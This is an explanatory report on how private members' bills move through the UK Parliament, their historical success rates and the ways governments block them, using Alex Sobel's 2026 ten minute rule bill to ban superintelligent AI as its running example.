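# Private members' bills on AI safety in parliaments where the government controls the agenda

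## What is a private member's bill, and who controls parliamentary time?

A private member's bill is a proposal to change the general law that comes from a legislator who is not a government minister. (It differs from a private bill, which affects only a particular place or organisation.) Some famous laws in the United Kingdom began this way. *Private members' bills*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, includes the 1967 laws that legalised abortion in Great Britain and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales. Most such bills achieve far less, largely because the government decides how the House of Commons, the elected chamber, spends most of its time.

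On Tuesday 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel had ten minutes in the Commons to propose a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion after questions to Treasury ministers, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands and two ministerial statements. The House was then due to return to the government's Health Bill. Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual" knew how to keep such a system under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Labour was in government, but early that afternoon, before Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach".

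The rules allowed an MP from the governing party to introduce a bill that his own government rejected, but they gave him very little claim on the House's time afterwards.

### Ministers, backbenchers and the stages of a bill

British ministers sit in Parliament. The party that can command a majority of the 650 MPs in the Commons normally forms the government, and its leader becomes prime minister. MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople are called backbenchers because they sit behind the leading figures of their parties. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, has backbenchers too. Each party also has whips, members who tell their colleagues how the party wants them to vote and make sure they turn up. ("The whip" can also mean the instruction itself.) The government's whips also help arrange the business of each House.

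Parliament works in sessions that usually last about a year. A private member's bill that has not completed every stage by the end of the session lapses, and its sponsor has to start again.

A private member's bill goes through the same stages as a government bill. At first reading, a clerk reads out the title without debate. At second reading, the House debates the bill for the first time and decides whether to support it in principle. A bill that passes second reading normally goes to a public bill committee, a small group of MPs who work through the clauses and can amend them. At report stage, the whole House considers the result and can amend it again. Third reading, often on the same day, is the last vote on the bill as a whole. The bill then goes through similar stages in the other House, where one of that House's members must adopt it. Both Houses must agree on the same text before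 the bill can receive Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, and become an Act.

The committee stage is more limited for private members' bills than for government bills. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) explains that only one committee at a time may consider these bills unless the government proposes a second, so bills can queue for it. The committee also takes no evidence from outside experts, which probably matters more for a bill that has to define a dangerous AI system than for one that corrects an anomaly in the law.

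### Why the government controls the timetable

The Commons runs on standing orders, which are rules that it makes for itself by majority vote. The one that matters most for backbench bills is No. 14, whose current text appears in UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business* (2022). Its starting point is that "government business shall have precedence at every sitting", and it then makes three main exceptions in each session:

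- 20 days on which opposition parties choose the business, 17 of them for the Leader of the Opposition and three for the leader of the second-largest opposition party;
- 35 days for business that the Backbench Business Committee, a committee of MPs, chooses, at least 27 of them in the main chamber;
- 13 Fridays on which private members' bills come before government business.

Backbenchers cannot use the 35 backbench days for private members' bills, because Standing Order No. 14 excludes those bills from its definition of backbench business. The definition also excludes motions to amend the order itself, so backbenchers cannot use the days to give themselves more time for legislation. They can use them to debate AI and vote on a motion about it.

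A government with a Commons majority controls parliamentary time mostly because it can expect its MPs to vote for the timetable that ministers propose. A simple motion is enough to set one. On 11 February 2026, for example, the House ordered that proceedings on a minister's police funding motion end within three hours (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 11th February 2026*, 2026, republishing the official record of debates). For its own bills, the government uses programme motions, which fix how long the stages will take. Private members' bills have no programme motion, so a debate on one is not guaranteed to reach a vote.

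Ministers' control of parliamentary time depends on votes, and they can lose it when enough of their own side refuse to support them. In 2019, when the government could not find a majority for its Brexit policy, MPs twice voted to give backbench bills precedence on days that would ordinarily have belonged to ministers. They passed two Acts intended to prevent the UK from leaving the European Union without a deal. The Institute for Government rightly treats this as an exception.

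Backbenchers once had a larger share of parliamentary time, at least formally. Under the July 1948 standing orders, held in the UK Parliament archive, "unofficial members" took precedence on Wednesdays and Fridays until Easter. Motions came first on Wednesdays and bills on Fridays.

### Three routes in the Commons

An MP who is not a minister can introduce a bill through the ballot, under the ten minute rule, or by simple presentation. All three produce the same kind of bill in law. They differ in how much attention the MP gets at the start and, above all, in the bill's place in the queue for a Friday debate.

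The ballot is a lottery that gives bills the best place in the queue for debate. Any backbench MP may enter by signing next to a number in a book, without naming a subject. In 2026 the book was open on 19 and 20 May, mostly in one of the lobbies where MPs vote, and the draw followed at 9 am on Thursday 21 May, as the Speaker had announced (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 19th May 2026*, 2026). A Deputy Speaker draws 20 numbered balls from a bowl, starting with twentieth place and finishing with first.

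The 20 winners then have a few weeks to decide what their bills will do. They present them on the fifth Wednesday of the session, when each bill needs only a short title and a long title, which describes its purpose in a sentence or so. In 2026, Damian Hinds, a Conservative, used a ballot place for the *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which would require the operators of certain automated online software to register and impose duties on them, including over access to material that other people have published online.

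House officials help all 20 MPs draft their bills. The top ten can also claim £200 towards the cost, though the Hansard Society notes that they rarely do and that the sum has not changed since 1971. If a bill looks likely to pass, the government lends its own professional drafters.

The ballot winners' main advantage is their head start. Standing Order No. 14 bars all other backbenchers from giving notice of a bill until the fifth Wednesday has passed. By then, the ballot bills have first claim on the early Fridays, and each of the top seven MPs can take the opening slot on one of them. MPs do not give a speech when they present a bill; they make the case for it at second reading.

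By contrast, the ten minute rule, which Sobel used, gives an MP a good audience at the start but a poor place later. There is one slot a day, on Tuesdays and Wednesdays after question time, when MPs are at Westminster. An MP gives notice between five and 15 sitting days ahead, and the whips allocate the slots among the parties according to how many MPs each has. The proposer speaks for up to ten minutes without interruption. One opponent may then speak for as long, and if any MP objects, the House votes on whether to let the bill in. Winning the vote only introduces the bill. The MP then hands a dummy copy to the clerk and names a Friday for second reading.

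The dummy may be the only version of a bill ever produced. According to UK Parliament's *Freight Crime Bill*, no papers had been published by April 2026 for that ten minute rule bill from the 2024–26 session. An MP who mainly wants to make the speech has little reason to draft the full text, but a bill cannot have its second reading until its text is printed. Under Standing Order No. 14, the day appointed for second reading lapses if the printed bill is not available by the end of the previous sitting day. In Sobel's case, ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill, had published the text the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

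Presentation is the easiest way for an MP to introduce a bill, but also the least useful. Any backbencher may give notice and introduce a bill once the ballot bills have been introduced. There is no speech or debate, and the bill does not need a text at that point. It joins the queue behind the bills already there. MPs use presentation for small corrections to the law, or to keep attention on a subject they have already raised by another route.

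### The route through the Lords

Peers also have a ballot, but to enter it they must submit the full text of their bill by the evening before the draw. The draw takes place the day after the State Opening, which begins the session. Each peer may enter one bill and cannot later swap it for another. The ballot selects 25 bills, according to the Institute for Government, and sets the order of their first readings. Once those bills have been introduced, any peer may introduce a bill on any sitting day. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a bill in the Lords to regulate AI, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) contains its full text from first reading on 4 March 2025.

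These bills have no fixed allotment of Fridays, and the sponsor has to negotiate a date for second reading, and for each later stage, with the government whips' office. Lords Whips' *Sitting Fridays* listed only four sitting Fridays from June to September 2026, with the possibility of more. On the last of them, 11 September, peers had five private members' bills before them, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026).

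Debate in the Lords is better than in the Commons. The sponsor opens, other peers speak, a minister has to reply, and peers do not generally try to use up the time so that a bill fails. But a bill that passes the Lords then needs an MP to adopt it, and it tends to reach the Commons late in the session, behind MPs' own bills.

### The thirteen Fridays

Each of the 13 sitting Fridays runs from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm, so all private members' bills in the Commons share about 65 hours a session, minus any time taken by urgent questions and ministerial statements. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026) records that the House chose dates from 4 September 2026 to 19 March 2027 for the 2026–27 session.

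The first seven Fridays, up to 15 January, are for second readings, and ballot bills come first. Only the first bill on the list is certain of a debate. Speeches have no time limit in practice, so one bill can fill the five hours, either because many MPs care about it or because a few want to stop it. When time runs out, the clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills. Any of these can still pass second reading without debate, but a single objection prevents this, and it often comes from the government.

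Friday 13 November 2026, the fourth of the session, shows how crowded these days can be. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 bills for second reading, on subjects from cancer strategy to glue traps. Divided evenly, the time would have allowed less than 14 minutes for each. Thirteen of the bills were in the name of one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch. Sobel's bill was not listed, although Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, had given that date for its second reading.

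From the eighth Friday, 29 January 2027 in this session, the order reverses and the most advanced bills go first. Bills returned from the Lords with amendments are followed by third readings, report stages, bills in or awaiting committee in the full chamber, and finally second readings. There is a good reason for this order, since a bill that has passed nearly every stage should not fail for lack of half an hour. But a bill still waiting for its second reading after mid-January has almost no prospect of a debate, however many MPs support it, and the thirteenth Friday is known at Westminster as the "slaughter of the innocents".

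If the government wants a backbench bill to pass, it can give the bill time on another day, but it rarely does.

### Handout bills and the limit on money

Some MPs who win a place in the ballot have no bill in mind, and ministers can offer them a handout bill, which a government department has drafted for a backbencher to introduce. It typically makes a technical change, or a small addition to existing law, for which the government has found no room in its own programme. Sometimes ministers prefer, for political reasons, not to take the bill through themselves. Government support gives the MP's bill a better than usual chance of becoming an Act, and the government gets extra legislation through in the hours that the House reserves for backbenchers. Handout bills can fairly be called private members' bills in procedure only, and they complicate any claim that the 13 Fridays lie outside the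 government's control.

The main purpose of a private member's bill also may not be to create a tax or increase public spending, because only ministers may introduce a bill to do that. A private member's bill can reduce a tax, however, and the list for 13 November included bills to exempt hospitality and sports education from value added tax. It can also increase spending as a side effect. An MP could not use this procedure for a bill mainly to fund a public laboratory for AI safety, but could use it to ban a kind of AI system, even if inspectors had to enforce the ban at public expense. In that case, the committee could not consider the clauses until the Commons had passed a money resolution, a motion authorising the spending, and only a minister can move one.

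## How often do private members' bills become law?

According to the Institute for Government, MPs and peers introduced 2,516 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them (4.4%) became law. Only 698 had a second reading debate scheduled, and many of those were so far down the list for their Friday that the House would not have reached them.

The 4.4% figure is correct, but it is a poor guide to any particular bill's chances because it averages bills that ministers wrote and supported with bills whose sponsors never published a text.

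### Success by route

The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* gives the numbers by route for each session from 2010–12 to 2023–24. The columns add up as follows:

| Route | Introduced | Became law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | 220 | 83 | 37.7% (about 3 in 8) |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% (1 in 57) |
| Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% (1 in 105) |
| Ten minute rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% (1 in 161) |
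| All | 2,520 | 110 | 4.4% (1 in 23) |

(The total is four higher than the Institute for Government's, which makes no difference to the rates.)

Ballot bills made up 9% of private members' bills but 75% of those that became law. A ballot bill was about 60 times as likely to become law as a ten minute rule bill.

The pattern holds over a longer period. The House of Commons Information Office's *The Success of Private Members' Bills* (2010) counts Acts by route from 1948–49 onwards. Its figures for 1997 to 2010 and the Hansard Society's for 2010 to 2023 add up to 163 Acts from private members' bills that began in the Commons: 135 (83%) from ballot bills, 20 (12%) from presentation bills and eight (5%) from ten minute rule bills.

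Presentation bills, which are introduced without a speech, become law at nearly three times the rate of ten minute rule bills, probably because more of them make small changes that nobody opposes. In July 1976 the Protection of Birds (Amendment) Bill, a presentation bill, went through all its Commons stages in 67 seconds, according to the House of Commons Information Office's *Private Members' Bills Procedure* (2010). MPs also use presentation to bring back a bill that won its second reading in an earlier session. Two of the 17 successes were the Brexit Acts of 2019, which did not depend on the ordinary Friday queue.

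The next session, from July 2024 to April 2026, fits the same pattern. Parallel Parliament's *Acts of Parliament currently before Parliament* describes 64 bills that received Royal Assent, and eight of them appear from their subjects to be private members' bills. A ministerial answer of 6 January 2026, which Parallel Parliament republished, confirms the first four:

- imports of dogs, cats and ferrets;
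- attacks on livestock by dogs;
- indemnities for spaceflight operators;
- absent voting in Scottish and Welsh elections.

Four more followed by early March, on unauthorised entry to football matches, licensing hours, secure academies and research into rare cancers. None of the eight was likely to divide the public. Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* lists two of them, on livestock and secure academies. The other six were ballot bills, a success rate of 30% for the session's ballot.

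### The odds of a ballot place

Ballot bills have a high success rate, but only MPs who win a place in the ballot can introduce one. In September 2024, 458 MPs entered the draw, according to UK Parliament's *Successful MPs in Private Members Bill ballot announced*. With 20 places, each had a 4.4% chance, which matches the overall success rate only by coincidence. Each had a 1.5% chance (7 in 458) of coming in the top seven and so being able to open a Friday's debate.

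Competition has grown slightly since 2024. Care Not Killing (2026), a group that campaigns against assisted dying, reports that 485 MPs entered the May 2026 ballot, the most in ten years, which lowers the chance of a place to 4.1%. An MP who entered five ballots at the 2024 odds would have about a one in five chance of winning at least one place.

An MP who signs the ballot book has, on average, about a 1.6% chance of winning a place and then seeing their bill become law (4.4% × 37.7%). That is more than twice the chance that a ten minute rule bill will become law once introduced. This estimate applies if the MP would use a place as ballot winners typically do, and many winners do not have a bill of their own when they are drawn.

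### Why the average misleads

Handout bills distort the ballot figure most. PoliticsHome's *Private Members' Bills* reports that Barry Sheerman, then a Labour MP, called one a "government bill once-removed". Many MPs are free to take one. The House of Commons Information Office noted in 2010 that over 400 usually entered the ballot and that a substantial proportion had no particular subject in mind. According to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, private members' bills are now most commonly used for narrow, technical issues or as government handouts.

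How much this matters depends on how many bills were handouts, which the published totals do not show. Suppose half of the 220 ballot bills were handouts and 70% of those passed. Handouts would then account for 77 of the 83 Acts, and only six of the 110 bills that MPs chose themselves would have passed, or about 5%. If a quarter were handouts and 70% of those passed, the rate for the other bills would be about 27%. The handout shares and the 70% pass rate are invented, but they show that the overall success rate of 37.7% is a poor guide to an MP's chances with an idea that did not come from a minister.

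In the 2022–23 session, 16 of the 20 ballot bills became law, compared with four of 20 in each of the 2013–14 and 2015–16 sessions. The basic procedure was the same each time, which suggests that a lot also depends on the bills and on ministers' attitude to them.

A high place in the ballot does not guarantee success either. According to the House of Commons Information Office's list of Acts, 24 ballot bills became law in the two sessions from 1961 to 1963, and only four of them came from the top seven places. The successes included bills on corn rents (11th), nursing homes (10th) and the sale of forestry land in Scotland (20th). MPs near the top of the draw can choose a contentious subject because they know that the House will debate it, whereas an MP in 18th place who wants an Act has every reason to choose an uncontroversial one. In the 2024–26 session, Kim Leadbeater came first, and her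 bill to legalise assisted dying passed the Commons but ran out of time in the Lords.

Many private members' bills lower the success rate because their sponsors never expected them to pass. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes Ten Minute Rule bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". Such a bill still counts as a failure in the statistics, even if its sponsor only wanted ten minutes of attention and got them.

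The average number of private members' bills that MPs introduced per sitting day also rose, from 0.6 in 1997–98 to 1.7 in 2023–24, according to the Institute for Government. Much of the increase came from presentation bills, which rose from 27 to 122 between those sessions. A single MP who introduces many bills, such as the member for Christchurch, can raise the figures. Each extra bill of this kind lowers the success rate but doesn't make it harder for a serious bill to pass.

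A private members' bill is much more likely to become law once it gets past its first debate. Between 2010 and 2024, more than half of the bills that received a second reading and secured a date for committee in their first House became law. Since there were 110 Acts, there must have been fewer than 220 such bills, so over 90% of all private members' bills fell before that point. Only 15 bills that had won a second reading fell in the second House.

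Bills usually win a second reading because ministers support them or because nobody objects, and the same advantages help them through the later stages. The figure of "more than half" therefore does not apply equally to every bill. A bill that narrowly passed second reading against the government's wishes would still need ministers to move a money resolution if it involved new spending, and its opponents could try again to block it at report stage.

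### Which Acts did the government support?

The most useful statistic for an AI bill that ministers oppose would be the success rate of private members' bills that the government opposed. The available figures do not provide it. UKPOL's *Successful Private Members Bills Between 1983 and 2024* (2024), which reproduces a House of Commons dataset, records each Act's route, title and sponsor, with the sponsor's party and constituency, but not the government's position on the bill.

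The sponsor's party is a poor guide to whether the government supports a bill. Departments offer handout bills to opposition MPs as well as to their own side, so an Act with an opposition sponsor may have been the government's idea. MPs from the governing party also introduce bills that their own ministers reject, as Alex Sobel did.

Extra debating time may be another sign of government support, though a government could give time because it thinks the House should decide, even if it doesn't want the bill to pass. Hansard's *Private Members Bills*, a written answer in the official record of debates, lists the backbench bills to which governments gave time from the mid-1950s and whether each became law. The death penalty abolition bill had its second reading in government time in March 1956 but fell after a defeat in the Lords.

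The government takes no side on some bills. On the recent assisted dying bill, for example, the Cabinet was split and MPs had a free vote, in which the parties did not tell them how to vote. Any division of the 110 Acts into "supported" and "opposed" would have to put such bills in one group or the other.

At least two of the 110 Acts (1.8%), the Brexit Acts of 2019, passed against the government's wishes. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other 108 did, but probably few passed against determined opposition. The Hansard Society judges that a private member's bill has no realistic chance of making progress without government support. This is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate, but the low numbers outside the ballot are consistent with it.

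### Were the odds ever better?

Backbenchers were much more successful in the 1960s, the decade of the major social reform Acts. The Institute for Government counts 172 private members' Acts in that decade (about 17 a year), compared with 71 under the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010 (about 5.5 a year) and 110 from 2010 to 2024 (about 8 a year).

The success rate fell even further than the number of Acts. Hansard's *Private Members Bills Royal Assent* has an official table for the sessions from 1957–58 to 1986–87. In the first of them, 24 of 45 bills became law, or 53%. Over the ten sessions from 1960–61 to 1969–70 it was 173 of 721, or 24%. (The table has one more Act for the decade than the Institute for Government.)

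Part of this decline reflects an increase in the number of bills. In the 1960s there were about 72 private members' bills a session. From 2010 to 2024 MPs alone introduced about 180 a session, excluding the very short 2019 session, when they introduced none. The number of Acts per session fell by a little over two fifths, from 17 to ten, while the number of bills competing for time more than doubled.

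Figures by route go back to 1983 in the House of Commons Information Office's guide to procedure. Combined with the Hansard Society's, they show what happened to each of the Commons routes:

| Route | 1983–97 | 1997–2010 | 2010–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | 131 of 279 (47%) | 55 of 258 (21%) | 83 of 220 (38%) |
| Presentation | 37 of 501 (7.4%) | 4 of 272 (1.5%) | 17 of 971 (1.8%) |
| Ten minute rule | 9 of 661 (1.4%) | 3 of 667 (0.4%) | 5 of 806 (0.6%) |
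| All three | 177 of 1,441 (12.3%) | 62 of 1,197 (5.2%) | 105 of 1,997 (5.3%) |

(The office's two factsheets disagree about a single ballot Act in 2007–08, so the middle column is one lower than the longer series above.)

The table leaves out bills that began in the Lords because the two sources seem to count them differently. The older series lists only 92 Lords bills for 1997 to 2010, probably because it includes only those that reached the Commons, while the newer one lists 523 for 2010 to 2024. Including them would make the overall success rate appear to fall from 5.5% to 4.4% after 2010, although the rate for bills that began in the Commons hardly changed.

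The success rate of ballot bills recovered after 2010, but that of ten minute rule bills did not recover as much. Ten minute rule bills were unlikely to become law even in the 1980s and 1990s, when backbench bills as a whole were more than twice as likely to succeed.

### A ten minute rule bill that the government opposes

A backbench AI bill's chance of becoming law depends on which type of private member's bill it is. Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence is a ten minute rule bill, and from 1997 to 2024 eight of 1,473 such bills became law. That is 0.5%, compared with 4.4% for private members' bills overall.

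The recent record is slightly worse. All five successes since 2010 fell between the 2014–15 and 2017–19 sessions, and none of the 254 ten minute rule bills in the four full sessions from 2019 to 2024 became law. This could be due to chance. If each bill had a 0.6% chance of becoming law, there would be about a one in five probability that none of the 254 would succeed.

The estimate must be lower for bills that the government opposes. The House of Commons Information Office explains that ten minute rule bills sometimes become law "if there is general consent", and a bill that ministers oppose does not have it. Even if ministers had opposed one of the five Acts passed this way since 2010, that would be one success in about 800 bills. The true rate for opposed bills may be lower still, but there are too few cases to measure it.

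A reasonable estimate of the chance that an AI bill in this position becomes law is therefore well below 0.5%, as long as the government opposes it and controls the timetable. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether ministers will change their minds about AI, which can't be estimated from the historical rates.

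## How is a backbench bill stopped, and could the rules be changed?

A government that dislikes a backbench bill seldom has to vote against it. In the 2019–24 parliament only one private member's bill, on hunting trophies, faced a vote at second reading, according to the Institute for Government. Most bills that fail run out of time, and several rules help opponents to make sure that they do. A bill meets the obstacles in roughly this order:

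| Obstacle | Who can use it | Does it need the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Low place in the queue | Nobody has to act | No |
| Talking out | Any MP, including a minister | No |
| A shout of "object" at 2.30 pm | Any MP | No |
| No money resolution | Ministers only | Yes |
| One committee at a time | Nobody has to act, but only ministers can propose a second committee | Partly |
| Lack of time in the Lords | Any peer who tables and debates amendments | Partly, because government whips help arrange the dates |
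| End of the session | Nobody has to act | Partly, because ministers choose when a session ends |

### The queue and the clock

A low place in the queue is enough to stop most bills. Yvonne Fovargue, a Labour MP who once came 15th in the ballot, told the Procedure Committee, a group of MPs that reviews how the Commons conducts its business, that campaigners lobbied her all the time although she knew her bill had no chance (*Oral evidence*, 2016). Opponents can also leave a bill less time by drawing out the debate on the one ahead of it. Mark D'Arcy, then a BBC parliamentary correspondent, told the committee how hard it was to explain to listeners that MPs were "talking endlessly about Peter Pan" to use up the time for the next bill.

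If the House does reach a bill, opponents can talk it out. If an MP is still speaking at 2.30 pm, there is no vote, and the bill has to wait for another Friday, when the House is unlikely to reach it. Supporters can respond with a closure motion, which ends the debate and forces an immediate vote. The motion needs a majority that includes at least 100 MPs, a figure that dates from the late 19th century.

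They also need the chair's permission. David Natzler, then Clerk of the House, its most senior official, told the Procedure Committee in February 2016 that a second reading would normally take three to four hours of debate before a closure. A Friday sitting lasts five hours, so the second bill can reach that point only if the first finishes within about two. The Off-patent Drugs Bill was second on its day. Patrick Grady, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP who had come to support it, complained that the Deputy Speaker twice refused a closure while a minister was talking, although everyone else who wanted to speak had done so.

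The 100 votes needed for closure are hard to get even for a popular cause. On Friday 21 October 2016, MPs debated a bill from the SNP's John Nicolson to pardon gay men convicted of offences that no longer existed. They called it the Turing bill, after the wartime codebreaker Alan Turing. A justice minister, Sam Gyimah, spoke for 26 minutes and was still speaking at 2.30 pm. The bill's supporters had forced a vote on closure, but only 57 MPs voted for it.

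David Lidington, then Leader of the House and the minister responsible for government business in the Commons, defended Gyimah in exchanges that Parallel Parliament (2016) republishes. He said the government had told Nicolson about a month earlier that it could not support the bill as it stood, and that Nicolson had published the text only a couple of days before the debate. He also said ministers would put their own version, with more safeguards, into a government bill. The policy therefore survived, although MPs never voted on Nicolson's bill.

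Ministers sometimes talk a bill out openly, as Gyimah did. D'Arcy recalled that Alistair Burt, a health minister, had told the House he would talk out the Off-patent Drugs Bill because the government did not want it. More often, backbenchers do the talking, and it is hard to know on whose behalf. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative MP, told the Procedure Committee in January 2016 that he had spoken at length on bills "at the request of the Whips". Isabel Hardman, a journalist at the *Spectator*, said other MPs had privately admitted the same to her. This suits a government that doesn't want to be seen opposing first aid lessons or free hospital parking for carers.

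### One word at 2.30 pm

A single MP can stop an undebated bill by shouting "object" when the clerk reads out its title at 2.30 pm. The MP doesn't have to give a reason, and the official record shows only that "Hon. Members" objected. In July 2002, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis asked whether he could show for the record that a government whip had just blocked a bill. The Deputy Speaker replied that Lewis could do so only in the words he had just used (Hansard, 2002).

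Objections can stop a whole list of bills within minutes. Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate* (2025) reproduces the record for 11 July 2025, when members objected to 27 second readings and one report stage, for bills on subjects from letter boxes to proportional representation. Three of the bills were then put down for 29 May 2026, by which time the session had ended. On the day of Lewis's complaint in 2002, another Conservative, Eric Forth, accused the Labour government of having "callously killed" 33 bills (Hansard, 2002). The Labour MP Claire Ward pointed out that the Conservatives had done the same in office.

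The Institute for Government notes that government whips have become less inclined to object to every undebated bill, and that a few more now pass. Thomas Docherty, a former Labour MP, gave the Procedure Committee an earlier example. A constituent of his predecessor, Willie Rennie, was sexually assaulted by her driving instructor, who turned out to have a previous conviction. Rennie introduced a ten minute rule bill to stop such people working as driving instructors. The Labour government thought the idea reasonable, nobody shouted "object", and the bill became law.

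The best-known objection came on Friday 15 June 2018, when Sir Christopher Chope, a Conservative MP, blocked a bill to make upskirting a specific offence. Upskirting means photographing under someone's clothes without their consent. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, had introduced the bill after a campaign led by Gina Martin, who had been upskirted at a music festival, and ministers supported it. The bill was eighth on the list, so it had no realistic chance of a debate and could progress that day only if nobody objected. Chope said afterwards that he was not against the ban but thought Parliament should debate a new criminal offence before creating one.

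There was an outcry, much of it from his own party. Within a week the government introduced its own bill, which became the Voyeurism (Offences) Act 2019 and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Daniel Gover, an academic at Queen Mary University of London, uses the case to show what a bill with no chance of passing can do. McKee reports in *Are private members' bills the best way to decide difficult issues?* (2026) that Gover thinks the bill's place on the list allowed Hobhouse to publicise the issue and then criticise the MP who had objected.

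Chope stopped the bill without the government's help. Hobhouse recovered with a great deal of help from ministers, who agreed with her and had parliamentary time of their own to use. If an MP objected to an AI bill that ministers opposed, the sponsor might get publicity but could not expect a government bill the following week.

### Money and the committee queue

A bill that passes second reading can still fail without anyone speaking against it. If it needs a money resolution to authorise spending, ministers can stop it by not moving one.

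In 2014, the Commons gave the Affordable Homes Bill, introduced by the Liberal Democrat MP Andrew George, a second reading by 306 votes to 231. The coalition government, in which his own party was the junior partner, never moved the money resolution. When George asked in June 2026 why the government would not adopt backbench bills that had the House's support, Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, replied that George's bill had got through clause 1 in committee and gone no further because the coalition had "stopped it" (Parallel Parliament, *Progression of Bills through Parliament*, 2026).

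George's bill failed despite a majority of 75. Supporters can end a long speech if enough of them turn up, but backbenchers cannot move a money resolution, however many of them support the bill. Withholding the money resolution is probably the most reliable way for a government to stop a bill after losing a vote on it.

The committee queue can do similar damage, though usually by accident. A committee on a private member's bill has no deadline. The Labour MP Daniel Francis told the June 2026 debate that he had sat on one that took 45 minutes and another, on the assisted dying bill, that took 100 hours. A bill waiting behind a committee that long would lose months unless ministers agreed to set up another. Ministers can therefore speed up the bills they like and leave the rest to wait.

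### The Lords and the end of the session

A bill that passes the Commons goes to the Lords, which sets no time limits on its debates. Any peer can table amendments and insist on debating them, and a small group can use up all the available Fridays, as opponents of the assisted dying bill did. The government has less control in the Lords than in the Commons because, as Campbell pointed out, it has no majority there and cannot set that House's rules.

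In principle, the Commons can override the Lords on most bills under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 if it passes the same bill again in the next session. England and Fox (2026) describe how this might work for private members' bills, and Campbell confirmed that the Acts apply to such bills. But the bill would have to get past every obstacle in the Commons a second time, probably after another MP had won a high place in the ballot and agreed to sponsor it.

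McKee notes that a private member's bill, unlike a government bill, cannot carry over into the next session. Opponents can therefore stop one by drawing out its stages until time runs out, without persuading anyone that it is bad.

### A few awkward MPs, or the rules?

MPs whose bills fail often blame particular colleagues. Efford's motion *CONDUCT OF CONSERVATIVE HONOURABLE MEMBERS AND PRIVATE MEMBERS' BILLS* (1998), which other MPs could sign, condemned a "small but organised group" of Conservatives for blocking bills on fireworks and other subjects. Charles Walker, the Conservative who chaired the Procedure Committee, later told Philip Davies, a fellow Conservative, that Davies and a few others had "almost destroyed people's faith in this place" (Hansard, *Procedure committee*, 2016).

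Davies reasonably replied that he cannot stop the first bill of the day if 100 MPs turn up to support it, and that a bill that can't attract 100 out of 650 lacks the support its promoters claim. Later that year Mark Harper, another Conservative, similarly complained about colleagues who said they supported a bill but did not think it important enough to attend.

One opponent can block a bill with a long speech or a shout of objection, but supporters need 100 MPs to vote for a closure motion to end the debate. Most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies, and one who gives that up to support a bill wastes the day if too few others come. Hardman asked the committee why anyone would bother. After a few closure motions fail, it makes sense for supporters to stay away, which makes the next one less likely to succeed.

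Removing the MPs who block bills would change little, because the rules let any individual MP do it and governments have good reason to encourage those who do. D'Arcy said that earlier governments had relied on other MPs who specialised in blocking bills on Fridays. Walker had noticed that the MPs who were good at talking out opposition members' bills "seem to go missing in action" when a government handout bill came up.

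### Proposals for reform, 2009 to 2016

In 2009, after the scandal over MPs' expenses, the House of Commons set up a committee to consider how the House should be reformed, chaired by the Labour MP Tony Wright. The House of Commons Reform Committee (2009) accepted that an elected government should have priority for its own business and be free to use its majority to pass it. But the committee thought it unacceptable that ministers could settle the fate of backbench bills "by procedural means rather than by decision of the House". It proposed that MPs vote each week on the agenda and that a committee of elected backbenchers schedule backbench business.

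The House created the Backbench Business Committee in 2010 but did not let it schedule private members' bills. MPs still don't vote on a weekly agenda. The Wright committee expected a government with a majority to get its way in such a vote. Ministers would, however, have had to make their case in public.

The Hansard Society's proposals were more detailed. Fox and Brazier (2011), in *Enhancing the role of backbench MPs*, suggested:

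- raising the time for private members' bills from 65 hours a session to about 80, and letting the Backbench Business Committee spread it over evenings, Wednesday mornings and Thursdays as well as some Fridays;
- ending each debate automatically, after three hours at second reading, three at report stage and one at third reading;
- allowing a few well-supported bills to carry over into the next session;
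- ending the government's power to decide whether more than one committee can sit, and letting committees hear evidence;
- moving report stage from the full House to a special committee.

The automatic limits would have made the most difference. The seven Fridays for second readings provide 35 hours, enough for 11 full debates of three hours each if a debate could continue from one Friday to the next. At present a determined group can limit the total to seven. Talking a bill out would no longer have worked at any stage in the chamber, because the House would have reached a decision however long anyone spoke. But the package did not remove the need for a money resolution, so ministers would have kept their veto over bills that cost money.

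In September 2013, the Procedure Committee proposed that MPs be able to vote at the end of a second reading debate (UK Parliament, *Private members' bills report published*, 2013). After the government responded, the committee proposed a softer version in 2014. As UK Parliament summarised it, the House would agree to a convention that a full day's debate on a backbench bill ends in a vote, as a debate on a government bill does. The Speaker could then limit the length of speeches. In an April 2016 speech republished by Parallel Parliament, an MP said the government had rejected the first proposal and had not replied to the second.

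The committee tried again that month with a new report, which called for a guaranteed vote on the first bill on each of the seven second reading Fridays. The Backbench Business Committee would choose up to four of these bills after hearing from MPs, who might have spent a year or more preparing them. The ballot would shrink from 20 places to as few as ten. No MP could have more than one presentation bill on the list for a day, and bills without a text would be removed from the list. The committee proposing the changes said that the existing procedures "would not have looked out of date in the nineteenth century", according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine.

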